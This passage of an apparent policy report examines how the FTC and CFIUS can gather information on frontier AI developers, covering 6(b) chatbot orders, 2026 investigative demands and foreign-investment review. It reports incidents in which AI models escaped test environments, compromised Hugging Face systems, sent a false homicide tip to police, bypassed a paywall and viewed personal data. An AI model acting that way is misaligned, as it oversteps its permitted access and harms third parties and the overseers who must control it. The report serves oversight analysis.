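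Only OpenAI and Alphabet received orders in both studies. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the chatbot study, so the FTC did not ask it in either study how it tested its models.

The FTC asked what companies had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, to limit their use by children and teenagers, and to tell users and parents about the risks. Ferguson said the study would help protect children and that keeping the United States ahead in the industry was also important. The 45-day deadline fell around the end of October 2025.

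### Testing and monitoring

The chatbot order was much more detailed than the earlier one and covered the models more directly. The FTC asked which model each chatbot used, who had built it and when it dated from. Companies also had to describe every protective measure they had considered or tested before releasing a chatbot, and give their reasons for rejecting any of them.

The companies also had to document their decisions to release each product. For every assessment of what the FTC called "negative impacts", a company had to identify the version it assessed, the problems it found, and the measures and thresholds it used to judge whether that version met its own standards. It also had to give the job title of whoever approved the release. The FTC wanted this information for the first version and every update that materially changed the product's features or capabilities, and an AI safety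 regulator would want much the same.

Companies had to explain how they detected problems after release, for instance through automated filters, human reviewers or complaints. For each harmful output that a company had linked to a negative impact, the FTC also asked for the date, the affected user's age group and what the company had done about it.

The FTC also asked the companies for all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised over negative impacts or the handling of personal data, along with each company's analysis and response. Such documents would be valuable to a security agency because employees often notice a problem before their company admits it.

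The order defines a negative impact as "any actual or potential adverse effect" related to a chatbot's outputs, use, design or software architecture. The definition isn't limited to harm to users. Read literally, it covers a test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, so OpenAI or Alphabet might have had to report the results of such tests on the models behind their chatbots. A company that wanted to disclose less could argue that the order covers only harm to users, because the FTC had announced a study of companions and had asked for many of the answers by age group, which makes sense only for that kind of harm. The FTC hasn't published the answers, so outsiders can't tell which reading the companies chose.

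Other parts of the order limited what the FTC would receive. A company could withhold legally privileged documents if it listed them in a log, so a developer whose lawyers had investigated a serious incident could try to withhold much of the file. The FTC also told companies not to submit customer records or communications protected by federal privacy laws, and it asked for de-identified complaints. The study would therefore be a poor way to identify someone who had used a chatbot to plan an attack, although it might show how often a company had dealt with such people.

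### Minors, money and personal data

The FTC asked for many of the figures by age group, including children under 13, teenagers 13 to 17, young adults 18 to 24, and people 25 or older. Companies had to describe how they decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, how they had trained their chatbots to handle them, and how common such conversations were among minors. They also had to list every method of checking a user's age they had used or considered, and produce any tests or red-team exercises on those methods. The FTC also asked when minors used the chatbots and what signs in their behavior or language would make the company step in.

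In its questions on monetization, the FTC wanted to know whether companies earned more when people talked to a chatbot for longer. Each company had to report monthly revenue and profit for each product and explain any link it had drawn between revenue and time spent. It also had to report the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of the time users spent on the product per day, so that the data would reflect the heaviest users. The FTC also asked about features designed to keep people chatting.

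In one of its financial questions, the FTC required any company that was not publicly traded to identify everyone with an ownership interest, the size of each stake and any position the owner held in the company. The answers could reveal foreign stakes in OpenAI or X.AI that CFIUS didn't know about, but only if they included the investors behind those companies. OpenAI's answer may not include them, because the FTC addressed its order to an operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, whose immediate owners may just be other parts of OpenAI.

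Companies had to list the categories of personal information they collected and say why they collected it, where they stored it, how long they kept it and which third parties received it. They also had to say who could access the data and how they monitored, logged and audited that access.

### Both orders against the 2023 duty

The table sets the FTC's questions against the three headings of the 2023 duty and adds a row for incidents.

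| Subject | Partnerships orders, 2024 | Chatbot orders, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The partner's influence on product development; no question about the integrity of training | Training data and methods, if the company built the model; no question about protection against tampering |
| Weights | Contracts that may show who could use the models; no question about protection | Who built each model; no question about who holds the weights or how they protect them |
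| Red-team results | No question | Tests of chatbots and the models behind them; dangerous capabilities only on a broad reading |
| Incidents | No question | Harmful outputs, complaints and employees' concerns; no question about break-ins or theft of weights |

In its chatbot order, the FTC asked who could access users' personal information, where the company kept it, and how the company logged and audited access. It did not ask the same questions about model weights. If it had, the answers would have covered most of the duty's second heading.

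The FTC asked what data had gone into each model but not whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could have changed it. It could easily have justified that question too, because someone who secretly alters a model's training data could make a chatbot mislead or manipulate its users, which is plainly a consumer protection issue.

Some serious incidents would also have fallen outside the chatbot order. The FTC defined an output as something a chatbot communicates to a user, and a user as a person in the United States who has visited the product. If a model got around its restrictions during an internal test, there would be no user and so no output to report. Documents about the incident could still have reached the FTC if an employee had raised it as a concern.

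The partnerships orders might have been more likely to reveal the hypothetical model that a developer uses only internally to find software flaws. The FTC asked for documents on how the partners made decisions about developing and launching products, and a cloud company that supplies the computing for a training run may well know what model it produced. A paper for the cloud company's senior management could mention the new model and what it can do. But an FTC reviewer looking for exclusivity terms would have to recognize why that mattered, and the study didn't require anyone to pass the information on to people who could get the flaws fixed.

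### What followed

By early December 2026 the FTC had not published a report on chatbots. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that he expected to release one "sometime next year". He said 6(b) studies usually take about five years, and that the FTC had chosen the companies for this one very selectively because he did not want to publish a report on an industry that had changed since the study began.

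Ferguson also said that the companies were cooperating and already sending data. The FTC had issued the orders about nine months earlier with a 45-day deadline, so some companies had probably obtained extensions or were answering in stages. The partnerships study was fast by the FTC's standards, taking a year from the orders to the report, but a frontier developer can replace the models it described in its answers within that time.

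The study had not led to an enforcement case by June either. Ferguson told MLex that he wanted to understand the market before "hitting them with enforcement actions", and that any cases would rest on established law against deception, unfairness and false advertising. Most of the FTC's AI cases under him had been about deception. In one, it settled with Workado over allegedly false claims that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that people had used to generate fake reviews, because it thought the complaint had unduly burdened AI innovation.

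While the FTC's study was pending, MLex counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies and more than 35 states that had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots. In early June, Florida's attorney general announced a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Ferguson praised the attorney general for it. Ferguson hoped the study would give Congress and state legislators evidence, since their debates had relied mainly on anecdotes and a few prominent incidents.

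In February 2026, two senators also urged the FTC to examine how AI companions affect vulnerable older people (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026, *Scott Gillibrand Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*). They described a man named Wongbandue, who had retired early after a stroke. A chatbot repeatedly assured him that he was talking to a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet. The figures from the 2025 orders may not help much with this request, because the FTC's standard age groups put users aged 25 and 75 in the same group.

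Ferguson preferred to study the industry first, but the FTC opened an investigation later that year. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents.

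## The FTC's demands over AI safety incidents

In summer 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of AI companies, and in October it sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to OpenAI and Anthropic. It was looking for legal violations and asked directly about security incidents. Its earlier partnership and chatbot inquiries had been studies, which it could start without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

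### How a CID differs from a 6(b) order

Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the agency send a civil investigative demand (CID) to anyone it has reason to believe may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies. The bar is low, because the FTC doesn't have to show that a violation took place before it sends a CID. But it can't use a CID merely to learn what frontier models can do, as it could with a 6(b) study.

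| | Section 6(b) order | CID |
|---|---|---|
| Reason needed | None | A possible violation |
| What the FTC can get | A written report and supporting documents | Documents, objects, written answers and sworn oral testimony |
| Who can receive one | Companies, except in some exempt industries | Any person or organization that may have relevant information |
| Approval | A vote of the commissioners | One commissioner's signature, under a resolution the Commission has passed |
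| Ten or more recipients | White House clearance | No clearance |
| If the recipient refuses | A daily penalty, a court order or both | A court order |
| Usual result | A published study | A complaint, a settlement or a closed file |

These differences make CIDs quicker to send. To start the partnerships study, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 on that specific set of orders. For CIDs, they can pass one broad resolution, and any commissioner can then sign demands within its scope. In November 2023 they passed a ten-year resolution covering AI products and services. The Paperwork Reduction Act also exempts CIDs, so the FTC could send them to every frontier developer and dozens of their suppliers without approval from the White House budget office.

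The FTC often sends CIDs to organizations that it doesn't suspect of anything. In early 2026, while it was investigating whether Microsoft had illegally monopolized business software, it sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). In an AI safety case, it could send CIDs to a developer's cloud provider, its contractors or a company that its model had hacked.

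Oral testimony is the other big advantage, because a company's lawyers can spend weeks polishing a written answer, while an executive who testifies must respond on the spot and under oath unless there are grounds to refuse, such as self-incrimination. The executive may bring a lawyer, but FTC staff can follow up on a vague answer immediately, for instance by asking who first noticed an incident and whom they told.

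A recipient normally has to meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss the demand and has at most 20 days to petition the Commission to limit or quash it. Petitions are public, so a company that wants to keep the investigation private has a reason to negotiate instead.

### Turning a safety failure into a violation

To bring a consumer protection case over an AI safety failure, the FTC has to show that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive, because the FTC Act doesn't prohibit unsafe AI.

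Congress wrote the test for unfairness into section 5 in 1994. A practice is unfair only if:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

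Suppose a developer's model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. To call this unfair, the FTC would first have to find injured consumers, such as people whose personal data the model had seen or who had lost access to a service. They could hardly have avoided the injury, since they didn't know about the test. The developer would reply that the injury was small and that such tests make its products safer. The outcome would depend on how many people the incident had affected and how badly, which has little to do with how dangerous the model was.

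The injured people don't have to be the developer's customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Neovi, which ran a website for creating checks. Fraudsters had used the site to draw money from other people's bank accounts. A developer whose poor security let a thief copy its model weights might be liable on similar reasoning if the thief then used the model to defraud people. If nobody had used the stolen model yet, the FTC would have to argue that the poor security was "likely" to cause substantial injury, which is harder to prove.

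Deception is usually easier to establish because the FTC can compare what a company said with what it did. If a developer had falsely told customers that it tested dangerous models only on isolated computers, the FTC would need to show that reasonable customers would have believed the claim and cared about it, but not that the model had harmed anyone. This theory works best against companies that describe their safety practices in detail, and is much harder to use against a developer that promises nothing, even if its security is worse.

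Private lawyers have also treated an AI safety incident as an unfair business practice. On September 29, 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The group accused OpenAI of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice", as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

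### The demand to OpenAI in 2023

The FTC had investigated OpenAI under these tests before. In a CID of July 2023, it asked whether the company had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices concerning privacy and data security, or risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm. The FTC asked about reputational harm because ChatGPT sometimes made up damaging statements about real people. It could ask how OpenAI built its models because it treated such statements as a possible injury to consumers.

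The agency asked what data OpenAI had used for training, where the data came from and how the company refined its models afterwards. It also asked how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a product and what it did to reduce false statements about people. Its security questions covered attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, and a bug in March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat titles and payment details.

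The FTC also asked for OpenAI's advertising. *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, a post by the law firm FKKS, lists requests for every public statement about the products' capabilities or accuracy, everything OpenAI had disclosed about their limitations and risks, and any research into how well consumers understood them. The FTC would need this material to prove deception. The answers on training and risk assessment would have been more useful to a security agency, but the questions focused on personal data and false statements, and much less on dangerous capabilities or theft of the model weights.

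The public learned this because the Washington Post obtained the 20-page demand and published it on July 13, 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about the leak. OpenAI's answers remained confidential and, as far as is publicly known, the investigation produced no complaint or settlement, so outsiders know almost nothing about what the FTC found.

### The incidents of summer 2026

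On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The FTC's investigation had already begun by then, according to Walker. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, write that it began before the incident, so the breach can't have been the FTC's original reason for investigating. The agency opened the investigation in the summer, so the breach probably took place in late June or July.

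Anthropic's models also caused problems outside their tests. On July 18, one submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company disclosed this on October 9 in a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Fortune reported that the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

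On October 25, Anthropic said that its model Claude had got around a paywall and collected aggregate voter counts for Georgia without authorization, though the counts were publicly available. The next day, the company's public IPO filing described how four models had reached real computer systems from a test environment that was supposed to be offline. One of them viewed an individual's personal data. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not disclosed these failures before, though it had already reported other cases of agents getting out of their test environments.

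The total number of incidents may be much larger. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Some of these may turn out to be harmless, but the figure suggests that the public had heard about only a small part of what the companies were examining.

### From confirmation to testimony

The FTC confirmed its investigation on September 30. It concerns the potential risk to consumers from the companies' technology, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety tests. The next day, leading AI companies had signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves.

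Ferguson was suspicious of the companies' warnings about AI. Shortly before the FTC confirmed the investigation, he accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. But he had also said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. An investigation of safety failures at the two best-known developers fits both views.

The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency was considering deception as well as unfairness. Anthropic described the demand as covering consumer protection, privacy,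 data protection, and product safety and security.

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands the next day but declined to say more. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether the agency asked how the companies protect their weights or asked for complete test results, because the phrase "safeguarding practices" could cover both.

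On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, though a spokesperson wouldn't say who they were or where they worked. By early December the agency had not announced a complaint or settlement.

Anthropic received the testimony demands on the day it began pitching its shares to investors. The company had warned in its filing of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety (quoted in Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). Curi thought the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm that warning. The evidence for this is thin, because OpenAI received a document demand of similar length on the same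 day and Anthropic's models had just misbehaved on government websites. Those incidents would make it hard for Anthropic to argue, as Media Matters did, that the FTC was retaliating.

### Why a nonprofit evaluator is involved

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, is also part of the investigation, according to Capelouto and Gold. As of mid-October, the FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations later, so METR may receive one even if the agency doesn't suspect it of wrongdoing.

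METR's nonprofit status, which can put an organization outside the FTC Act, matters mainly if the FTC wants to bring a case against it. In 1999 the Supreme Court let the agency pursue a nonprofit dental association because the association provided substantial economic benefits to its members, who were dentists in business. METR could answer that it is a research group with no such members.

METR would have a weaker argument against a demand for evidence about someone else. Section 20 applies to "any person" who may have relevant information, and it defines a person to include any legal entity. The FTC would say that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which are businesses, and that METR was only a witness. The Media Matters case did not settle whether the FTC's argument works.

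An evaluator's files may contain test results from before a model's release, notes on what the developer refused to let the testers see, and messages in which the two sides disagreed about a risk. FTC staff could compare these with the developer's account. A confidentiality agreement with the developer would not by itself excuse METR from complying with an FTC demand.

Developers usually choose whether to give outside evaluators access, and they may become more careful about whom they choose if they expect the evaluators' notes to reach the FTC. They may also limit what evaluators can test or write down. The government could then lose some of its best independent sources on future tests, even if it gains a good record of past ones.

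### How much a security agency could learn

Of the FTC's inquiries so far, this one comes closest to covering what a government needs to know about the security of advanced AI. The October demands cover security incidents directly, unlike the 2023 reporting duty and the chatbot orders. Internal records of an escape should show what the model could do, how long the company took to notice and whether its safeguards worked. Sworn testimony could also reveal why the company waited to tell anyone.

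But the answers come late. The FTC sent its demand to OpenAI 85 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI then needed time to collect its documents. By then, Hugging Face and the public already knew about the attack. The FTC could still discover details that OpenAI had left out, or incidents that nobody had reported, which would be the most valuable result. But it can't discover an incident that the company itself has missed, and the two-month delay over the Philadelphia tip shows that a developer may be slow to notice what its own model has done. For quick warnings, the administration relied on a separate instruction in October that told companies to report incidents immediately.

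A company also answers differently when it is under suspicion. OpenAI was already facing a civil suit from Florida's attorney general, and on the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of other state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety. A company facing such suits has good reason to let lawyers run its internal investigations, claim privilege where it can and interpret each question narrowly. Its engineers may also become more cautious about what they put in writing. A government body might get franker answers if it only wanted to understand the incidents and could promise not to use the answers in a case.

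The FTC would probably not learn about the hypothetical model that a developer uses only internally to find software flaws. The model has not escaped or harmed a customer, so the agency would have no obvious violation to investigate. An investigation already open might uncover the model if documents about safeguards mentioned it and FTC staff understood them. The agency would have a better case if the company had publicly promised to tell software makers about serious flaws it found. Hiding those flaws would make the promise misleading, provided customers cared about it.

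A settlement could let the government monitor a company long after the investigation ends. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can negotiate an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In data security cases, such orders have often required outside assessments every two years for twenty years. An order against a frontier developer could require similar assessments of how it isolates its tests, protects its weights and records incidents. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledged that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

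The FTC would have to make those terms specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable data security without specifying what the company had to do. For an AI developer, FTC staff would need to specify what makes a test of a dangerous model secure, in terms that would stay useful as models change.

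## When a foreign investment in an AI company reaches CFIUS

CFIUS can question a frontier developer only when a foreign person buys into it or gains new rights in it. A president created the committee in 1975, and Congress wrote its reviews into law in 1988 (Latham & Watkins, *CFIUS Key Questions Answered*, 2025). The Treasury Department chairs the committee. Its powers are in section 4565 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*), and the detailed rules are in part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

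### Control, or a smaller stake with privileges

CFIUS may review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business in any industry. The statute defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the holder uses it. According to eCFR's *Control*, that power can come from a majority of the votes or a "dominant minority". An investor with 30% could therefore control a company whose other shareholders each own 1%.

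A smaller stake counts only if the company is a TID US business, meaning that it deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also receive at least one of these privileges:

- access to material nonpublic technical information;
- a seat on the board, the right to observe its meetings, or the right to nominate a member; or
- a say, beyond voting its shares, in important decisions about the company's critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

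The rules call such a stake a "covered investment". The statutory definition, which FindLaw reproduces, depends on the investor's rights and sets no minimum percentage. A foreign company's 0.5% stake would qualify if it came with a board observer seat, but a 9% stake with no special rights would not.

"Technical information" covers unpublished knowledge that someone needs to design, develop, test or make a critical technology, or that explains the design, location or operation of critical infrastructure. It doesn't include financial results. If a developer's models are not a critical technology, an investor can learn how the company trained them without receiving technical information in this sense.

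CFIUS can also review a change in an existing investor's rights, or a deal that the parties structured to avoid review. But it can review a minority investment only if the investor gets equity or a right to acquire it later. The FTC's partnerships study found that cloud companies could learn a lot about their partners' models. If a foreign cloud company had the same access under a service contract, without shares or control, CFIUS could not review the arrangement.

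The rules on minority stakes exclude "excepted investors", who must have close ties to certain allied countries. The rules also exclude some foreign investments made through a US-managed fund. Under the conditions in the eCFR, the foreign investor can't, among other things, control the fund or its investment decisions, or receive technical information through a seat on its advisory board.

### Is a frontier developer a TID US business?

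A developer with a popular chatbot almost certainly qualifies as a TID US business because of the personal data it holds. The definition on FindLaw includes any company that collects sensitive personal data of US citizens, "directly or indirectly". Under part 800, such data includes information about health and financial distress, but the company must generally hold data on more than a million people or tailor its products to national security agencies or their staff. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and the best-known chatbots have far more than a million users. A developer that kept no user data might not qualify on this ground, even if its models were dangerous.

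Critical infrastructure is a less likely route to CFIUS review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to part 800* lists specific assets and the functions paired with them, starting with major internet networks and telecommunications services that directly serve certain military installations. Training an AI model isn't one of the listed functions. A developer might still qualify through something else it owns, such as a large power plant connected to the grid.

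Critical technology is the most relevant category for model security, but CFIUS can't add a model to it simply because the model is dangerous. eCFR's *Critical technologies* refers to other agencies' lists, including the military munitions list and parts of the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The statute also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under a 2018 export law. The committee's chair can use what CFIUS has learned from its reviews to recommend technologies for that group.

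In 2024 the Commerce list included advanced chips but very little AI software. The Institute for Law & AI found one narrow entry, for software that trains neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery. A developer that designs its own advanced chips could therefore be a critical technology company even if its models don't count as critical technology.

### What the export controls of 2025 and 2026 changed

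In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have changed this. It put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on the Commerce Control List and required a license to export them. Items on that list count as critical technology if Commerce controls them for certain reasons, such as regional stability, which is its reason for controlling advanced chips. If the rule had controlled weights for the same reason, a developer of such a model would have become a critical technology company, and some of its foreign investors would have had to file with CFIUS. The rule didn't cover published weights, and export controls generally don't apply to software that anyone can download.

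Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, and in June 2026 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the administration's position as a policy of not enforcing it. CFIUS's definition covers items "included on" the Commerce list, with no condition about enforcement. A cautious investor would therefore check whether Commerce had formally deleted the entry for weights before assuming they were not a critical technology.

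On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular exporter needs a license. The letter covered Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Reuters (2026) saw the letter and reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

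In his letter, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was section 4817 of title 50, the part of the 2018 export law that covers emerging and foundational technologies. CFIUS's statute refers to the same section in its definition of critical technologies, so the letter arguably made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 critical technologies and Anthropic a critical technology company. The second was a rule against exports for military intelligence, which would not have had this effect because it restricts users and uses and is not part of CFIUS's definition.

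There are good arguments that the letter did not make the models critical technologies. *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* (50 U.S.C. 4817) requires the President to identify these technologies through a regular interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. If a court decided that the letter did need this review, an investor could argue that Commerce had never validly controlled the models under section 4817.

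Mayer Brown raised other doubts, noting that before June 2026 Commerce had not claimed that a model was controlled technology in its own right, separate from its weights and source code. Commerce had also said in three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access to software was not an export. The remote-access objection would help an Anthropic customer more than an investor, because the test in CFIUS's filing rules is whether a company would need a license to export its technology to the investor, even if it has no plans to do so. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive.

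On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models. A license was "no longer required", according to the June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The June controls therefore changed Anthropic's position under CFIUS for at most 18 days and did not affect other developers.

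They could still affect a deal from that period. CFIUS's mandatory filing rule depends on a technology's status at an early point in the transaction, such as when the parties sign a binding agreement. In the government's example, a product joins the munitions list after the parties sign but before the deal closes, so they don't have to file. By the same logic, an investor that signed with Anthropic on June 20 might have had to file even if the deal closed in August. The government doesn't publish "is informed" letters, so outsiders can't be sure whether any other developer has received one.

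### When the parties must file

Most filings for minority investments are voluntary, as Proskauer's *Treasury Issues Final CFIUS Rules Implementing FIRRMA* explains. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* sets out two exceptions, both limited to TID US businesses.

One exception concerns foreign governments. Under eCFR's *Substantial interest*, the parties must file if an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in the company and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. When a state owns the investor through another company, a small change in ownership can determine whether the parties must file. Suppose the state owns 75% of a holding company that owns 51% of the investor. The rules treat the holding company as a parent with 100% of the investor, so the state's share is 75%. If the holding company owned only 49%, it would not be a parent. The state's share would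 then be 75% of 49%, or 36.75%, and the parties would not have to file on this ground.

Under the other exception, the parties must file if the company makes a critical technology that it would need US authorization to export to the investor, or to certain large shareholders of the investor. The investor must also be gaining control or one of the privileges that make a small stake reviewable, but its stake need not reach 25%. If the June 2026 letter did make Anthropic's models critical technologies, a 1% investment with an observer seat could have required a filing, because the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

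A mandatory filing must reach CFIUS at least 30 days before the deal is complete. In 2023 the Treasury published guidance that an investment is complete when the investor first receives shares, even if the investor's rights come later. In its example, an investor buys 25% on July 1 but can't exercise control until CFIUS finishes its review, and the filing is still due by June 1. Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues (2023), in *CFIUS Issues Guidance On Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors*, objected that this seemed to contradict what the Treasury had said in 2020 and could keep young companies from getting money when they needed it. The guidance helps the government because CFIUS hears about the deal before the developer depends on the investor's money.

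In 2023 the penalty for failing to make a required filing could reach $250,000 or the value of the transaction, and a later rule raised the maximum. Investors also have a reason to file voluntarily, because clearance limits CFIUS's power to reopen the deal. CFIUS can generally do so only if a party gave it false or incomplete information or materially breached the conditions for approval.

### How long a review takes

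The parties can begin with a declaration, a short form that generally runs to no more than five pages, or with a full written notice. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a notice, start a review on its own initiative, or say that it can't reach a decision from the declaration alone. A notice takes longer:

| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
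| Before acceptance | 10 business days for each draft or formal notice | CFIUS comments or accepts the notice, if the parties agree that it has jurisdiction |
| Review | 45 days | Agencies assess the effect on national security |
| Investigation | 45 days | Agencies look further at unresolved risks, or at a foreign government taking control |
| Extension | 15 days | The chair allows more time in extraordinary circumstances |
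| President | 15 days | The President decides whether to block or unwind the deal |

These limits total 120 days from when CFIUS accepts the notice. The parties can withdraw a notice with CFIUS's approval and file it again, which restarts the clock. They did this with about a quarter of notices in 2025, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). The clock stops when Congress fails to fund the government, which happened for about four months in total across 2025 and 2026.

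The Treasury is developing the Known Investor Program, a faster process for some frequent investors, who would answer detailed questions about themselves before they propose a deal. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) says the program shouldn't be read as changing CFIUS's jurisdiction or the statutory time limits unless the Treasury adopts final procedures. Officials could learn more about a sovereign wealth fund through the program before the fund approaches a developer, but they would not learn anything about the developer.

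### What the government learns from a filing

A declaration contains little more than basic facts about the parties, the stake and the investor's rights. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) requires much more in a notice. The parties must explain the transaction, trace the investor's ownership and hand over side agreements, which might reveal a promise of technical access that the main contract leaves out. The US company describes its products, its government contracts and any products subject to export controls, and supplies its cybersecurity plan if it has one. The investor explains its plans for the business.

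Of these documents, the cybersecurity plan is the most useful for getting the information covered by the 2023 reporting duty, since it may describe how the developer protects its model weights. The standard contents of a filing don't include red-team results or a list of the models the company has trained, so CFIUS would have to ask for them.

CFIUS can ask questions about an investment, and it expects quick answers. Fagan and colleagues say the deadline for responding is three days for a notice and two for a declaration, compared with the 45 days the FTC gave recipients of its chatbot order. CFIUS may also require the names of a fund's passive investors and copies of their side letters, even if the fund has promised to keep them secret. A developer that wants approval before a funding round closes has a strong incentive to cooperate.

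The committee can also understand technical answers better than it used to. In 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists. According to Kirkland & Ellis, they assess what a technology can do, how easily someone could transfer it and what a foreign buyer would learn from access to it. The committee is therefore likely to ask a frontier developer where its weights are, who can copy them and how much an investor's engineers would see.

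The Director of National Intelligence must analyze the threat that a transaction poses and incorporate the views of the relevant intelligence agencies. The analysis is due within 30 days after CFIUS accepts a notice and must identify gaps in what the agencies know. If the Director has analyzed the same foreign investors within the previous 12 months, basic threat information may be enough. The Director receives every notice but has no vote, which helps to keep the intelligence assessment separate from the decision.

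CFIUS may learn more about the investor than about the AI from this analysis. Its rules divide risk into three parts: the investor's intentions and ability to cause harm, the weaknesses of the US business, and the consequences if someone exploited them. The intelligence agencies are well placed to judge whether a foreign government directs a fund. To judge the other two parts, officials need to know what the developer's models can do and how well the developer guards them, and much of that information has to come from the developer.

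### Deals nobody filed

A foreign investor may try to avoid questions by not filing, so the statute requires CFIUS to look for unfiled deals. Its staff use classified intelligence, news reports, tips from the public and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 they identified thousands of transactions, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings in nine.

An inquiry usually starts with a letter asking the parties about the deal, the investor and the US business. If they don't file voluntarily, CFIUS can request a filing or start a review itself, a decision the statute reserves for senior officials. It can do this years after the deal closes. In 2025, for instance, the President ordered a Chinese company to give up a business it had bought in 2020.

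By the time a foreign investment reaches CFIUS, the investor may have had years of access to the company's technology. A review can force a fund to sell its shares, but the fund's employees will still know what they learned about how the company trained its models. CFIUS is also likely to miss small private deals, because a developer doesn't have to announce that it has given a minor investor a board observer seat.

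### A state fund buys 3%, then 10%

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a foreign government wants to invest in a frontier developer worth $200 billion. The fund is not an excepted investor. The developer runs a popular chatbot, and the user data it holds makes it a TID US business. Nothing it makes, including its models, is a critical technology.

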